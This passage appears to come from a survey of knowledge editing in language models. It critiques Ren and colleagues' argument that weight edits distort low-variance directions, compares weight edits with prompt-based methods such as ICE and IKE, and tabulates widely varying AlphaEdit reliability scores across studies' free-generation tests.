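Ren and colleagues argue that the geometry of a model's internal states makes weight edits risky. They take the states that many texts produce at one layer and split them into perpendicular directions. Some directions vary a great deal from text to text, and others hardly at all. If an edit moves the state by $c_k$ along direction $k$, its relative effect is

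$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $n$ is the number of texts and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the signal in that direction. Suppose an edit shifts two directions by 0.01 each. If their usual signals are 10 and 0.001, the shift is a thousandth of the first signal and ten times the second.

The argument assumes that the model has many directions with a very weak signal, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to work, and that the directions stay roughly the same over a short run of edits. If every edit also pushes the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

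None of this shows that the model loses knowledge. A direction with almost no signal may carry nothing that later layers use, and Ren and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming otherwise. The premise is also weaker in some layers than in others. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1, close to where many editors work, the effective number of dimensions is 79 percent of the maximum, and it drops to 25 percent only in the last layer.

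As evidence, Ren and colleagues report that larger distortions go with lower reliability for MEMIT and ROME, with rank correlations of −0.96 and −0.86. But more edits would increase both distortion and damage, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. For AlphaEdit the correlation is −0.20, no better than chance. The theory therefore doesn't explain why some weight edits destroy a model and others leave most of its abilities intact. Ren and colleagues call it a hypothesis that further tests could refute, and they don't reject weight editing altogether.

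### The case for weight edits

Weight edits don't slow down the model's answers, whereas prompt-based methods make the input longer and retrieval adds a search to every question. A slow edit could therefore be worthwhile for a fact that millions of people ask about, but keeping a fact as text takes less computation when hardly anyone asks about it.

ICE and IKE put the new fact in the prompt. They show how well a model can use the right text, but they assume that someone has already found it. Models also easily abandon facts given in the prompt, as the doubt tests by Ma and colleagues showed for IKE.

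Yang and colleagues excluded in-context methods because they wanted to test whether edits persist without the fact in the prompt. That is the right test for someone who publishes a model's weights, since other people will run the model without the publisher's store of facts. A company that runs its own service can either edit the weights or supply facts in the prompt, so a comparison limited to weight edits may leave out its better option.

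### Uneven use of stricter tests

Papers that report free generation may use quite different tests. *HoReN* cuts the output at the target's length and counts matching tokens, while *CrispEdit* lets the model stop on its own and uses a judge to assess the output. *MetaKE* keeps CounterFact's original comparison of probabilities.

AlphaEdit's reliability on zsRE illustrates how little the phrase "free generation" pins down. All five scores below come from Llama-3 or Llama-3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, after sequential edits:

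| Study | Edits | Test | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, natural stopping, judge | 18.7 |
| Jung and colleagues | 743 | Chat format, target within 16 tokens | 53.8 |
| He and colleagues | Whole dataset | Up to 50 tokens, judge | 69.5 |
| *CrispEdit* | 3,000 | Instruction, up to 40 tokens, judge | 70.1 |
| Gu and colleagues | About 1,000 | Instruction, judge | 84.4 |

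The number of edits doesn't explain the order of the scores, because the study with the most edits has the second-highest score. Gu's figure is high partly because the unedited model already gave a third of the target answers. In Li's test, the unedited model gave only 2.8 percent of them. Li's test is also the only one of the five in which the model is prompted to reason before answering, and the model may revert to the old fact while reasoning, as the DeepSeek models did. AlphaEdit's settings may also differ between the studies, and Ren and colleagues found the method sensitive to them. Running two of these tests on the same edited model would show how much of the 66-point spread comes from the test.
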